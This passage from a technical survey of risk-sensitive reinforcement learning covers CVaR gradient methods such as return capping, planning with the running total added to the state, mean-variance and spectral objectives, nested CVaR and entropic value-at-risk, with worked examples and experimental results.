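The agent does not know the best policy's VaR, so the cap follows the current policy's VaR, with smoothing. If the cap equals the current VaR, the capped return differs from the weight in the standard CVaR gradient only by a constant and the factor $\alpha$, so the expected gradients agree up to that factor. A flat tail would therefore still give a zero gradient. In the maze with a flat tail at −32, for example, every capped return would be −32. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues never let the cap fall below a chosen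 minimum, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, so that reaching the target gives a higher capped return than wandering.

They tested the method on a harder version of the maze, without the limit on step costs. The table shows how many of six runs ended with each behaviour at level 0.05. CVaR-PPO is their own version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes.

| Method | Long path, best CVaR | Short path | Did not reach the target |
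|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a betting game with six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each, the policy trained with the standard gradient learned to bet almost nothing, while return capping produced a cautious policy that was profitable. In a route-planning problem, CVaR-PPO did about as well as return capping in six of eight runs and failed to reach the goal in the other two. The main plot leaves out those two runs, but an appendix includes them.

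The results depend on the minimum cap. Setting it to the VaR of the best policy worked best in the betting game, as the theory suggests, but worst in the mazes. With a high cap, the shorter path through a maze still earned more, so the agent settled on it before discovering the longer one. A lower cap made all successful paths nearly equal at first, which gave the agent time to explore. On a simulated moon landing, the "do nothing" minimum did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to train a risk-neutral policy first to find a good value, which took 400,000 extra steps.

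### Mixtures, tail predictions and quantiles

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) builds the policy from a risk-neutral part and an adjustable part. The risk-neutral part can learn from all episodes, so the CVaR gradient only has to change behaviour where caution matters. This suits problems that call for caution in only some states. In the moon-landing task of Mead and colleagues, the two parts tended towards landing on opposite sides, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

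Ju-Hyun Kim and Seungki Min's method, as Luo and Delage describe it, trains a predictor of the probability that an episode will end in the worst $\alpha$ fraction, given the state and the total reward so far. It multiplies each reward by this probability, so every episode contributes to the gradient estimate. The method depends on the predictor's accuracy, and the probability it has to learn shifts whenever the policy changes.

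Luo and Delage add a VaR term to the CVaR objective. For each episode they draw a starting risk level between 0 and $\alpha$ and update it after every reward using the VaR recursion. An action receives a positive weight if the probability of missing the target after it is below the current level, and a negative weight if it is above, so each action gets its own credit. If the weight on the VaR term shrinks to zero during training, the convergence guarantee of the ordinary CVaR gradient still applies. It is not known whether the VaR term alone would converge to the best Markov policy.

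They compared the methods on three problems, with ten runs each and 20 episodes per update:

- In a maze at level 0.1, the standard gradient and the tail predictor failed. Return capping reached high returns but did not always choose the cautious path. The combined method did so quickly and reliably.
- In a moon landing at level 0.2, one side of the ground added a random reward with mean 0. Only the combined method learned to land almost always on the other side. The mixture policy was slightly better than the standard gradient.
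- In a pendulum task at level 0.2, the standard gradient learned to avoid the noisy region but improved slowly. Return capping and the tail predictor achieved high returns without consistently avoiding it. The combined method did both.

With 20 episodes at level 0.1, the standard gradient gives non-zero weight to only one or two episodes, depending on how it computes the quantile. The comparison therefore shows how the methods behave with very little data per update, and provides little evidence about larger batches. In the last two problems, avoiding the noise does not lower the mean return, so a cautious policy can also have the best mean. Mead and colleagues added 70 points to the risky side of their moon landing so that the two objectives would conflict.

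### When the reward comes only at the end

A language model trained on human feedback often receives a single reward, given for the finished answer. There are then no earlier rewards to remove from an action's weight, so the gradient of the mean also uses just one weight per episode, and a risk objective loses no step-level credit by comparison. Return capping reduces to replacing the reward $r$ with $\min(r, C)$. Bad episodes are still scarce, and the VaR must still be estimated.

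Lepel and Barakat mention 2024 work in which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune language models with a utility function from prospect theory. Their objective leaves out probability weighting, so it is an expected utility and avoids the biased weights of the full CPT value.

Learning the reward from human comparisons adds another cost. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximises static CVaR when it never sees numerical rewards. After each of $K$ episodes, a person compares the episode with a fixed reference, and an adversary may flip up to $C$ of the answers. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall from the best policy is, up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, at most proportional to

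$$d\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\alpha}.$$

At level 0.05, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as for the mean, and the second is 20 times as large. The second grows faster because CVaR can multiply the weight of a single bad episode by $1/\alpha$, which multiplies any error in that episode's reward by the same factor. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where a false answer would do the most damage. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this consistently reduced the shortfall compared with weighting all comparisons equally. The experiments did not include training a language model.

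## Adding the running total to the state

Gradient methods for CVaR, variance and CPT value learn from sampled episodes and can stop at a local optimum. An agent that knows or can estimate the transition probabilities can instead add the running total to the state, which gives every expected utility of the return an ordinary Bellman equation. CVaR and the mean minus a variance penalty are not expected utilities themselves, but each is the maximum of a family of expected utilities indexed by a single number. The agent can therefore plan for each value of that number and keep the best result.

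### A Bellman equation for any expected utility

Suppose the agent wants to maximise $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ for a fixed function $f$. Let $Y_t$ be the running total at time $t$, so that $G = Y_t + G_t$. The augmented state is the pair $(S_t, Y_t)$. An action moves the agent to $(S_{t+1}, Y_t + R_{t+1})$ with probabilities that depend only on the current pair and the action, so the pair has the Markov property.

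Let $W_t(s,x)$ be the best achievable average of $f(G)$ when the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ with running total $x$. Then

$$W_t(s,x) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,W_{t+1}(S_{t+1},\, x + R_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\,\big], \qquad W_T(s,x) = f(x).$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the mean in a problem whose only reward is $f(Y_T)$, received at the end. All the results for the mean apply here. In particular, some deterministic policy that depends only on the time, the state and the running total is at least as good as any history-dependent policy.

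The running total removes the need for the translation property, and every expected utility already has the independence property.

### The threshold form of CVaR

For a threshold $y$, the shortfall of a return is $\max(y-G, 0)$, the amount by which it falls below $y$. Consider

$$h(y) = y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(y-G,0)].$$

Raising $y$ slightly raises the first term by the same amount, but it also raises the shortfall of every return below $y$, so the slope of $h$ is $1 - P(G<y)/\alpha$. The slope is positive while the probability of a return below $y$ is less than $\alpha$ and negative once it is more, so $h$ peaks at the VaR. At the peak, $\alpha h(y)$ is the probability-weighted sum of the outcomes below $y$, plus $y$ times the remaining probability in the worst $\alpha$ fraction, $\alpha - P(G<y)$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the CVaR.

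At level 0.5, the slope of $h$ for the lottery from the coin example is 0.6 between −50 and 10 and −0.4 between 10 and 100. So $h$ peaks at 10, where $h = 10 - 2 \times 0.2 \times 60 = -14$.

This formula, which return capping also uses, is due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. It makes CVaR a maximum over $y$. The agent also maximises over policies, and two maximisations can go in either order:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\max(y-G,0)] \Big\}.$$

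For a fixed $y$, minimising the average shortfall is an expected-utility problem, which the agent can solve by ordinary planning on the augmented state. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method that searches over the single threshold $y$ and solves this planning problem for each value it tries.

The counterexample to the risk-level recursion is a good test. The agent moves with equal probability to the left state, which pays 10, or to the right state, where it chooses between a certain 0 and the gamble on −50 or 100. The table shows $h(y)$ at level 0.5 for each plan.

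| Threshold $y$ | Certain 0 | Gamble | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 | −50 |

The largest value in the last column is 0, the correct CVaR, and the plan that achieves it takes the certain 0. The risk-level recursion gave 4 because it swapped the order of a maximum and a minimum.

The table lists only four thresholds because, for any policy, $h$ peaks at a possible return. With discrete rewards, the search therefore only needs to check those values. Hill climbing from a single starting point could miss the best threshold, because the last column, as a function of $y$, is a maximum of several concave curves and need not be concave. Here its slope changes from −1 to −0.4 at about $y = 33$, where the gamble becomes the better policy.

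### One planning run for every threshold

The shortfall depends on $y$ and the running total only through their difference, the remaining target $b_t = y - Y_t$. If the agent stores $b$ instead of the running total, a single backward pass finds the best plan for every starting value of $b$, and so for every threshold $y$. The risk level $\alpha$ appears only in the outer search, so the same pass also works for every risk level.

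Adding the running total to the state avoids a limitation of policies that track the risk level. In the problem where the left state gives a reward of 200 and the right state has three options, such a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level. The table shows the average shortfall of each option in the right state.

| Option in the right state | Target 0 | Target 200 | Target 600 |
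|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| −100 or 300 with equal probability | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 150 | 200 | 300 |

The best thresholds for starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 200 and 600. At these thresholds, the options with the smallest shortfall are the certain 0, the middle option and the large gamble, respectively, which are the correct choices. One policy covers all three levels because the remaining target differs between them.

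Errors in the inner plan matter more when $\alpha$ is small, because the formula divides the shortfall by $\alpha$. Suppose one option always returns 0 and another returns −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Their average shortfalls differ by at most 0.01 at any threshold, yet their CVaRs at level 0.01 are 0 and −1. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that if the plan is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every threshold, and the search uses a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$, the loss in CVaR is at most $4\varepsilon$. The example contradicts this bound, which needs a factor of $1/\alpha$.

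### Mean minus variance

The same method works for the mean minus $c$ times the variance. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$, and only the squared mean prevents the objective from being an expected utility. But a square is a maximum of straight lines:

$$(\mathbb{E}[G])^2 = \max_y \{\,2y\,\mathbb{E}[G] - y^2\,\},$$

because the right-hand side equals $(\mathbb{E}[G])^2 - (y - \mathbb{E}[G])^2$, which is largest when $y$ is the mean. Substituting this gives

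$$\mathbb{E}[G] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_y \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[(1+2cy)\,G - c\,G^2\big] - c\,y^2 \Big\}.$$

For a fixed $y$, the first term is an expected utility.

In the earlier example, the first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent then adds 0 or 10. Take $c = 1$ and $y = 10$, so that the inner utility is $21G - G^2$. It is 0 for a return of 0, 110 for a return of 10 and 20 for a return of 20. Adding 10 therefore raises the utility after a first reward of 0 but lowers it after a first reward of 10. The best plan adds 10 only after a first reward of 0, and its value is $110 - 100 = 10$, which is the correct score for a return that is always 10.

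Planning for other values of $y$ shows what the outer search has to deal with.

| Range of $y$ | Best plan | Score as a function of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | Always add 0 | $-20 - (y-5)^2$ |
| 4.5 to 14.5 | Top up after 0, stop after 10 | $10 - (y-10)^2$ |
| Above 14.5 | Always add 10 | $-10 - (y-15)^2$ |

The score has one peak of 10 at $y = 10$ and another of −10 at $y = 15$. The algorithm of Xia and Yu sets $y$ to the mean of the current policy and plans again. Once at $y = 15$, it would stay there, because the best plan for that $y$ always adds 10 and has a mean of 15.

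Searching over a grid of $y$ values avoids this problem. If the nearest grid point is $\delta$ away from the best $y$, the loss is at most $c\delta^2$. One backward pass is again enough for the whole grid, because the objective for a fixed $y$ can be written as $y + \mathbb{E}[(G-y) - c\,(G-y)^2]$, where the expectation depends only on the difference between the return and $y$.

Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, treat a family of objectives in this way. Besides CVaR and the variance, the family includes the mean absolute distance from the median and a variance that weights the two sides differently. They train a neural network policy that receives the time, the state and the running total, and adjust the extra number by gradient steps. For a fixed policy, the average score is convex in the extra number, so finding its best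 value is easy. The example above shows that this no longer holds once the policy responds to the number. The method requires the objective to be a maximum of expected utilities, which excludes the CPT value with its usual weights.

### What the larger state costs

Planning time grows with the number of possible running totals. In the partition problem, that number can double with every step. When rewards are arbitrary real numbers, the running total is continuous and the agent has to approximate it.

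Discounting changes how the remaining target moves. If the target is 10, the reward is 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent still needs 6 in today's units. A reward at the next step counts for only 0.9 of its size, so the new target is $6/0.9 \approx 6.67$. In general,

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - R_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The method of Bäuerle and Ott also pays the agent only at the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that this delays the learning signal even when the environment gives informative rewards at every step. When episodes never end, the final payment never comes. The Bellman equation for the average shortfall is then

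$$W(s,b) = \min_a \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[W\Big(S',\, \frac{b-R}{\gamma}\Big)\Big],$$

and nothing in it depends directly on a reward. The function that is zero everywhere satisfies it.

Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution to the Bellman equation, but the true shortfall grows without limit as the target rises. Value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly to an initial guess, stays at zero if it starts there, so every action gets the same value. Starting from $\max(b,0)$ works because the targets grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, which cancels the factor of $\gamma$ applied in each pass.

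Bäuerle and Ott guaranteed the correct answer by allowing only functions with the right shape, including the right growth as targets get large. A table of initial values can meet this condition, but it is unclear how to enforce it for a neural network or in Q-learning.

### Paying the agent as rewards arrive

Muni and colleagues remove the problem by measuring progress instead of shortfall. Write $b^+$ for $\max(b,0)$, which is the shortfall if the agent earns nothing more. Their value function $V$ is the largest average amount by which the agent can reduce this number. A reward $R$ then contributes

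$$b^+ - (b-R)^+$$

as soon as it arrives, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\, b^+ - (b-R)^+ + \gamma\, V\Big(S',\, \frac{b-R}{\gamma}\Big) \Big].$$

Without discounting, these are the adjusted rewards used in return capping, the gradient method of Mead and colleagues. Capping uses the same split of the objective, although Muni and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

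The new function is bounded by $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the distance between any two bounded functions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so value iteration converges to the right answer from any bounded starting point. The best CVaR follows from

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{y^+}{\alpha} + \frac{V(s_0,y)}{\alpha} \Big\}.$$

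The target can also stay within fixed limits. Future rewards can add up to at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction, so once the target is outside that range, the agent is certain to reach it or certain to miss it, and the exact distance no longer affects the value.

For the computation, Muni and colleagues round the target to a grid with spacing $\Delta$. If all rewards are zero or negative, rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. An agent can always arrange this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which shifts the CVaR of every policy equally. The policy from the lower bound has a true CVaR at least as high as its computed value, a guarantee that the risk-level recursion lacks. The error of either bound is at most

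$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}.$$

This can require a fine grid. With rewards of size at most 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 152,000 targets per original state. The number of targets grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Learning from samples does not have the same problem. When the agent observes a transition, it can calculate how every target on the grid would have changed, so one real step updates the values for all targets. Muni and colleagues prove that this version of Q-learning converges, under the usual conditions on step sizes, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every original state, even if it does not visit every combination of state and target.

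They tested both algorithms on a grid where a robot loses 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. With 5,000 targets, one run of each algorithm produced policies for all risk levels from 0.01 to 1. For small $\alpha$ the policies had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and they entered fewer craters as $\alpha$ fell. Q-learning agreed closely with value iteration except at levels between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The upper and lower bounds got closer together as the grid became finer. All the experiments used tables, and they left combining the method with neural networks to future work.

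### Planning with whole distributions

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total the stock, and they keep the full distribution of the future return for every pair of state and stock. The user chooses the initial stock, for instance the negative of the target. At each step the agent picks the action whose distribution of stock plus future return scores best.

With a finite horizon, the method finds the best policy in every problem if and only if the objective has two properties. The first is a form of independence. If one set of distributions is at least as good as another in every augmented state, this must stay true after any random mixing of the states. The second is that multiplying all outcomes by $\gamma$ must not reverse a preference, because at time $t$, stock plus future return equals the original quantity divided by $\gamma^t$. For infinite horizons with discounting, the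 guarantee also requires the objective to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution changes the objective by at most a proportional amount.

The table applies these conditions to several utilities, where $x$ is the return minus the target.

| Goal | Utility | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Small average distance from the target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Finite horizon, and infinite with discounting |
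| Small average shortfall (the inner problem for CVaR) | $\min(x,0)$ | Finite horizon, and infinite with discounting |
| High probability of exceeding the target | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise 0 | Finite horizon |
| Small average squared distance | $-x^2$ | Finite horizon |
| High probability of exceeding the target by a margin $m$ | 1 if $x>m$, otherwise 0 | Finite horizon without discounting |
| Mean minus variance (the inner problem) | $x - cx^2$ | Finite horizon without discounting |

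The third row fails for infinite horizons because of a tie. Suppose the agent can either stop and collect 1 or wait and collect 0, and the goal is only to get a positive return. Stopping now achieves the goal, and so does waiting one step and then stopping, since the discounted reward is still positive. The planner may therefore choose to wait. The same tie occurs at every later step, so the agent can end up waiting forever and earning nothing.

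CVaR itself violates the independence condition even on the augmented state, so the agent still needs the outer search over the starting stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz objective that satisfies the independence condition is an expected utility.

The distributional method can optimise some objectives that ordinary planning with a redesigned reward cannot. One example scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. The practical gain is small in this case because a policy that maximises the probability of a non-negative return also maximises this score. That probability is an expected utility, so ordinary planning with a redesigned reward can maximise it.

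They also consider the average of the best $\alpha$ fraction of returns, for a risk-seeking agent. Here the outer search is a minimisation, and the best policy may have to randomise. Take the one-step choice from the discussion of CPT, between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.5, with $\alpha = 0.75$. Either option alone scores 1, and choosing between them with equal probability scores about 1.17. The outer search finds this correct value at the threshold 0.5, but both options are equally good there, and a planner that always picks the same one scores only 1. The guarantee that Ávila Pires and colleagues give for this case does not account for such ties.

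### Tests with a neural network

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea at a larger scale with DηN, a version of deep Q-learning that takes the stock as an input and predicts quantiles of the future return. On a 4 × 4 grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, a single trained network produced returns close to each requested target, with an average error of at most 0.15 for targets between −8 and 7.

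In a test of CVaR, the agent could collect a safe reward of 1 or a reward of 3 that required crossing a cell with an even chance of a −2 reward. The agent took the safe reward at low risk levels and the risky one more often as the level rose. This is weak evidence of caution, since the bad outcome of the risky path also totals about 1. With a discount factor of 0.997, the CVaRs of the two options at low levels are about 0.988 and 0.994. Sometimes the agent collected nothing, which is never optimal. Errors in the predicted distributions could make all actions look equally good at the chosen starting stock, so the agent moved at random. Dividing by the discount factor then pushed the stock further from zero until no reward could make a difference.

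The larger test used the Atari game Pong, where the agent had to achieve a given score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. The table shows averages over 12 training runs.

| Requested discounted return | Achieved | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

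Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the failure at 4 came from a lack of training episodes with such high returns. They obtained these results only after replacing the stocks in the stored experience with randomly chosen ones, which is possible because the game does not depend on the stock. Muni and colleagues use the same fact to update all targets at once.

Discounting limited the test because points scored later change the discounted return less. At 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes it by about 0.32, and one scored after a minute by only 0.07, so they cut the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The experiments show that one network can serve many targets, but include no comparison with other risk-sensitive methods.

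In the infinite-horizon case, Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether an optimal return distribution always exists, whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, or whether the method can optimise anything other than an expected utility.

### Other ways of discounting

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the method to discount weights that do not shrink by a constant factor. With hyperbolic discounting, for example, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$. When $k = 1$, the first step of delay halves the weight, but the tenth reduces it by only one eleventh. The stock update therefore divides by the ratio of successive weights instead of by $\gamma$.

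They also convert the stock plus future return back into the units of the starting time before applying the utility. This removes the need for the condition about multiplying outcomes by $\gamma$, so the method covers the mean minus a variance penalty with discounting. But the policy must depend on the time as well as the augmented state, and the horizon must be finite and known.

In their example, an agent commits to one of six destinations at different distances. With exponential discounting at 0.8 per step, a risk-neutral agent prefers the second destination, an agent with a moderately cautious exponential utility prefers the third, and a more cautious one prefers the fourth. With hyperbolic discounting at $k=1$, the same agents prefer the first, fifth and sixth, respectively. Hyperbolic discounting therefore makes the risk-neutral agent take a nearer gamble, but makes the cautious agents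 wait for a safer, more distant reward.

For infinite horizons, Moghimi and colleagues follow the risk-sensitive plan up to a chosen time and then switch to maximising the mean. With a smooth utility, the loss from switching is small if the switch is late enough, because distant discounted rewards are small and the utility is almost linear over small changes. The exponential utility with discounting becomes nearly risk-neutral over time for the same reason.

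### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.5, for instance, gives the lottery from the coin example a value of $12.5 - 7 = 5.5$. Each CVaR in the average has its own threshold, so with weights $w_i$ and levels $\alpha_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_i}(G) = \max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\Big(y_i - \frac{\max(y_i-G,0)}{\alpha_i}\Big)\Big].$$

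For fixed thresholds, the expression inside the expectation is a piecewise linear utility with a bend at each threshold, and planning with the running total works as before. If the average runs over a continuous range of levels, the outer search is over functions that assign a threshold to each level. The best function gives the VaR of the best policy at each level.

One backward pass covers all sets of thresholds that differ by a common shift, because a shift only changes the starting target. The gaps between thresholds change the shape of the utility, so each combination of gaps needs its own pass. With 100 evenly spaced candidates, one threshold takes one pass and three thresholds take 5,050. An agent can instead alternate between planning for the current thresholds and resetting them to the VaRs of the resulting policy. This never lowers the objective, but it can stop at a local optimum,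 as the same method can for the variance. With discounting, the gaps must grow over time, so the utility fails the scaling condition and the policy has to keep track of time.

### How many samples learning takes

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) shows that adding the running total to the state does little to increase the data an agent needs, although a larger state usually requires more. The paper studies any objective that can be written as an expected utility optimised over some parameters, in problems with $T$ steps and costs between 0 and 1. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it can sample the next state for any state and action.

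They plan on the augmented state with per-step costs equal to the change in the utility of the running total, which generalises the split for CVaR. If the utility has slope at most $L$, the number of samples that suffices to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is, up to logarithmic factors and the number of outer parameters, proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,T^4 L^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

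where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of original states and actions. Evaluating a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with the running total takes a factor of $T$ fewer. For the mean, $L$ is 1, and both bounds match the best possible ones.

The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible running totals. The agent has to learn how the original state changes, but not how the total changes, because it updates the total by adding each reward. The extra coordinate therefore requires more memory and computation, but hardly any more data.

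More cautious objectives can have a larger slope $L$, which makes the bound larger. For CVaR, $L$ is $1/\alpha$, so at level 0.05 this general bound is 400 times as large as for the mean. For a cautious exponential utility, $L$ can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, which fits Liang and Luo's exponential lower bound for that objective. The bounds assume that the agent can sample from any state. An agent that has to reach a state before it can learn about it must also explore.

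## Substitute objectives that can be solved recursively

Planning with the running total can find the policy with the best CVaR, but it is slow when there are many possible totals. An alternative is to keep the original state and replace the objective with one that has a Bellman equation on that state. Planning then takes about as long as it would for the mean, but the policy that is best for the substitute may do badly on the original objective.

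### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the value of what follows:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\big].$$

A higher value at a next state never lowers the CVaR at the state before it, so the agent can work backwards, as it does for the mean.

Suppose an episode consists of 100 tosses of a fair coin, each paying 0 or 1. The return has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and its static CVaR at level 0.5 is about 46. The nested CVaR is computed backwards from the last toss. The worst half of that toss's outcomes is a payment of 0, so the toss is worth 0. The same is then true of each earlier toss, so the nested CVaR of the whole episode is 0, a return that occurs in about one episode in $10^{30}$.

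Good luck on some tosses usually offsets bad luck on others, so after $T$ tosses the static CVaR is only about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ below the mean, while the nested CVaR is $0.5T$ below the mean. An agent maximising the nested CVaR would choose a certain 1 over 100 tosses, although the tosses give a higher return in all but about 8 in $10^{29}$ episodes.

A level closer to 1 makes the nested value less extreme. At level 0.926, each toss is worth 0.46 and the whole 100-toss episode is worth 46, which matches the static value at level 0.5. With 10,000 tosses, the matching level is 0.992, so the matching level depends on the episode length.

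*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), shows that the nested value is a poor approximation of the static one. According to *RASR* (2022), the nested form of a similar tail measure is typically too conservative. But nesting can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain 0 or to a gamble that pays −100 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise. The static CVaR at level 0.5 is the average over the worst half of all episodes, which includes every −100, so it is −10. The nested CVaR first averages the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, which gives 60, and then takes the worse of 0 and 60, which is 0. An agent that could pay 5 to avoid the coin would therefore do so under the static objective but not under the nested one.

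### The case for nesting

An agent that maximises nested CVaR never has a reason to revise its plan halfway, and it needs no memory of past rewards. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists these as the advantages of nested measures. It lists as the drawback that bad outcomes compound from step to step.

A stronger argument comes from robust control, the design of policies that still work when the model is wrong. The nested CVaR is the lowest mean return that the adversary from the dual form of CVaR can cause with a fresh budget at every step. At level 0.926, the adversary can raise the chance of a 0 from 0.5 to 0.54 on every toss, which lowers the mean return to 46. This calculation is sensible if the agent suspects that all its coins have the same bias, because a shared bias does not average out over many tosses.

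*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses the nested form because it takes less computation. Its agents observe only part of the state and plan by simulating a tree of possible futures. At each branching point, the planner averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled values. In benchmark tests, these planners had lower tail risk than their risk-neutral counterparts.

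Sampling errors also compound. Pariente and Indelman's error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps when $\alpha$ is below 1. With ten steps left, the factor is 55 for the mean and 2,036 at $\alpha = 0.5$. So although the recursion takes little computation when the probabilities are known, it may need many samples when they are not.

### Choosing each action by its CVaR

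Distributional agents often pick the action whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR at a fixed level. They pass that full distribution back to the previous state, whereas the nested recursion passes back a single number. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that this procedure can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the nested nor the static CVaR.

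The coin tosses illustrate their result. The agent first chooses between a certain 2 and a game. The game starts with 100 compulsory tosses, followed by 100 rounds in which the agent can toss again or take a certain 0.01. The table shows the CVaR at level 0.5 for three plans.

| Plan | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Play, then take 0.01 in every later round | 1 | 47 |
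| Play and toss in every round | 0 | 94.4 |

A distributional agent chooses the second plan. In each later round, the worst half of a toss is 0, so the agent prefers 0.01. At the start, it compares the certain 2 with the full distribution of the game, whose CVaR is 47, and decides to play. The first plan is best under the nested objective, and the third is best under the static objective.

Muni and colleagues list several algorithms that select actions in this way, most published before Lim and Malik's result. Lim and Malik also proposed a modified recursion, but *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that they focus on problems where some Markov policy on the original state has the best static CVaR.

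### Entropic value-at-risk

The exponential utility $U_\lambda$ has a Bellman equation on the original state. It is also a static objective, so it does not depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Its weakness is that the parameter $\lambda$ is hard to interpret and depends on the unit of measurement. Hau and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed $\lambda$ may prefer one option when it counts in dollars and another when it counts in cents.

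Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces $\lambda$ with a risk level. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2012 as an approximation to VaR. For any negative $\lambda$, the quantity $e^{\lambda(G-z)}$ is at least 1 whenever the return is at most $z$, so

$$P(G \le z) \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(G-z)}\big].$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives $z = U_\lambda(G) - (\log\alpha)/\lambda$. The return is at or below this number with probability at most $\alpha$. Each $\lambda$ gives such a number, and EVaR is the highest of them:

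$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\lambda<0}\Big\{U_\lambda(G) - \frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

Since rescaling the rewards only shifts the best $\lambda$, the choice between dollars and cents no longer matters.

EVaR is never higher than CVaR, which is never higher than VaR. EVaR is the lowest because its adversary can choose any distribution of episodes that the CVaR adversary can. The EVaR adversary may choose any distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. The CVaR adversary multiplies probabilities by at most $1/\alpha$, which always keeps the divergence within this limit.

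The gap between the EVaR and the CVaR varies between problems. For the lottery from the coin example at level 0.5, the VaR is 10, the CVaR is −14 and the EVaR is −31.4. For the 100 tosses, the EVaR is 44.1, close to the static CVaR of 46.

To maximise EVaR, the agent can exchange the order of two maximisations:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\lambda<0}\Big\{\max_\pi U_\lambda(G) - \frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

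The inner problem is ordinary planning with an exponential utility. The outer search is over a single number, $\lambda$, as it is for CVaR, but here the state stays the same size. The best policy is therefore Markov and does not need to randomise. The outer objective can have several peaks in $\lambda$, so Hau and colleagues search a grid, spaced to keep the loss below a chosen tolerance. In their experiments, this typically took 20 to 50 planning runs.

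### Discounting and episodes that end at random

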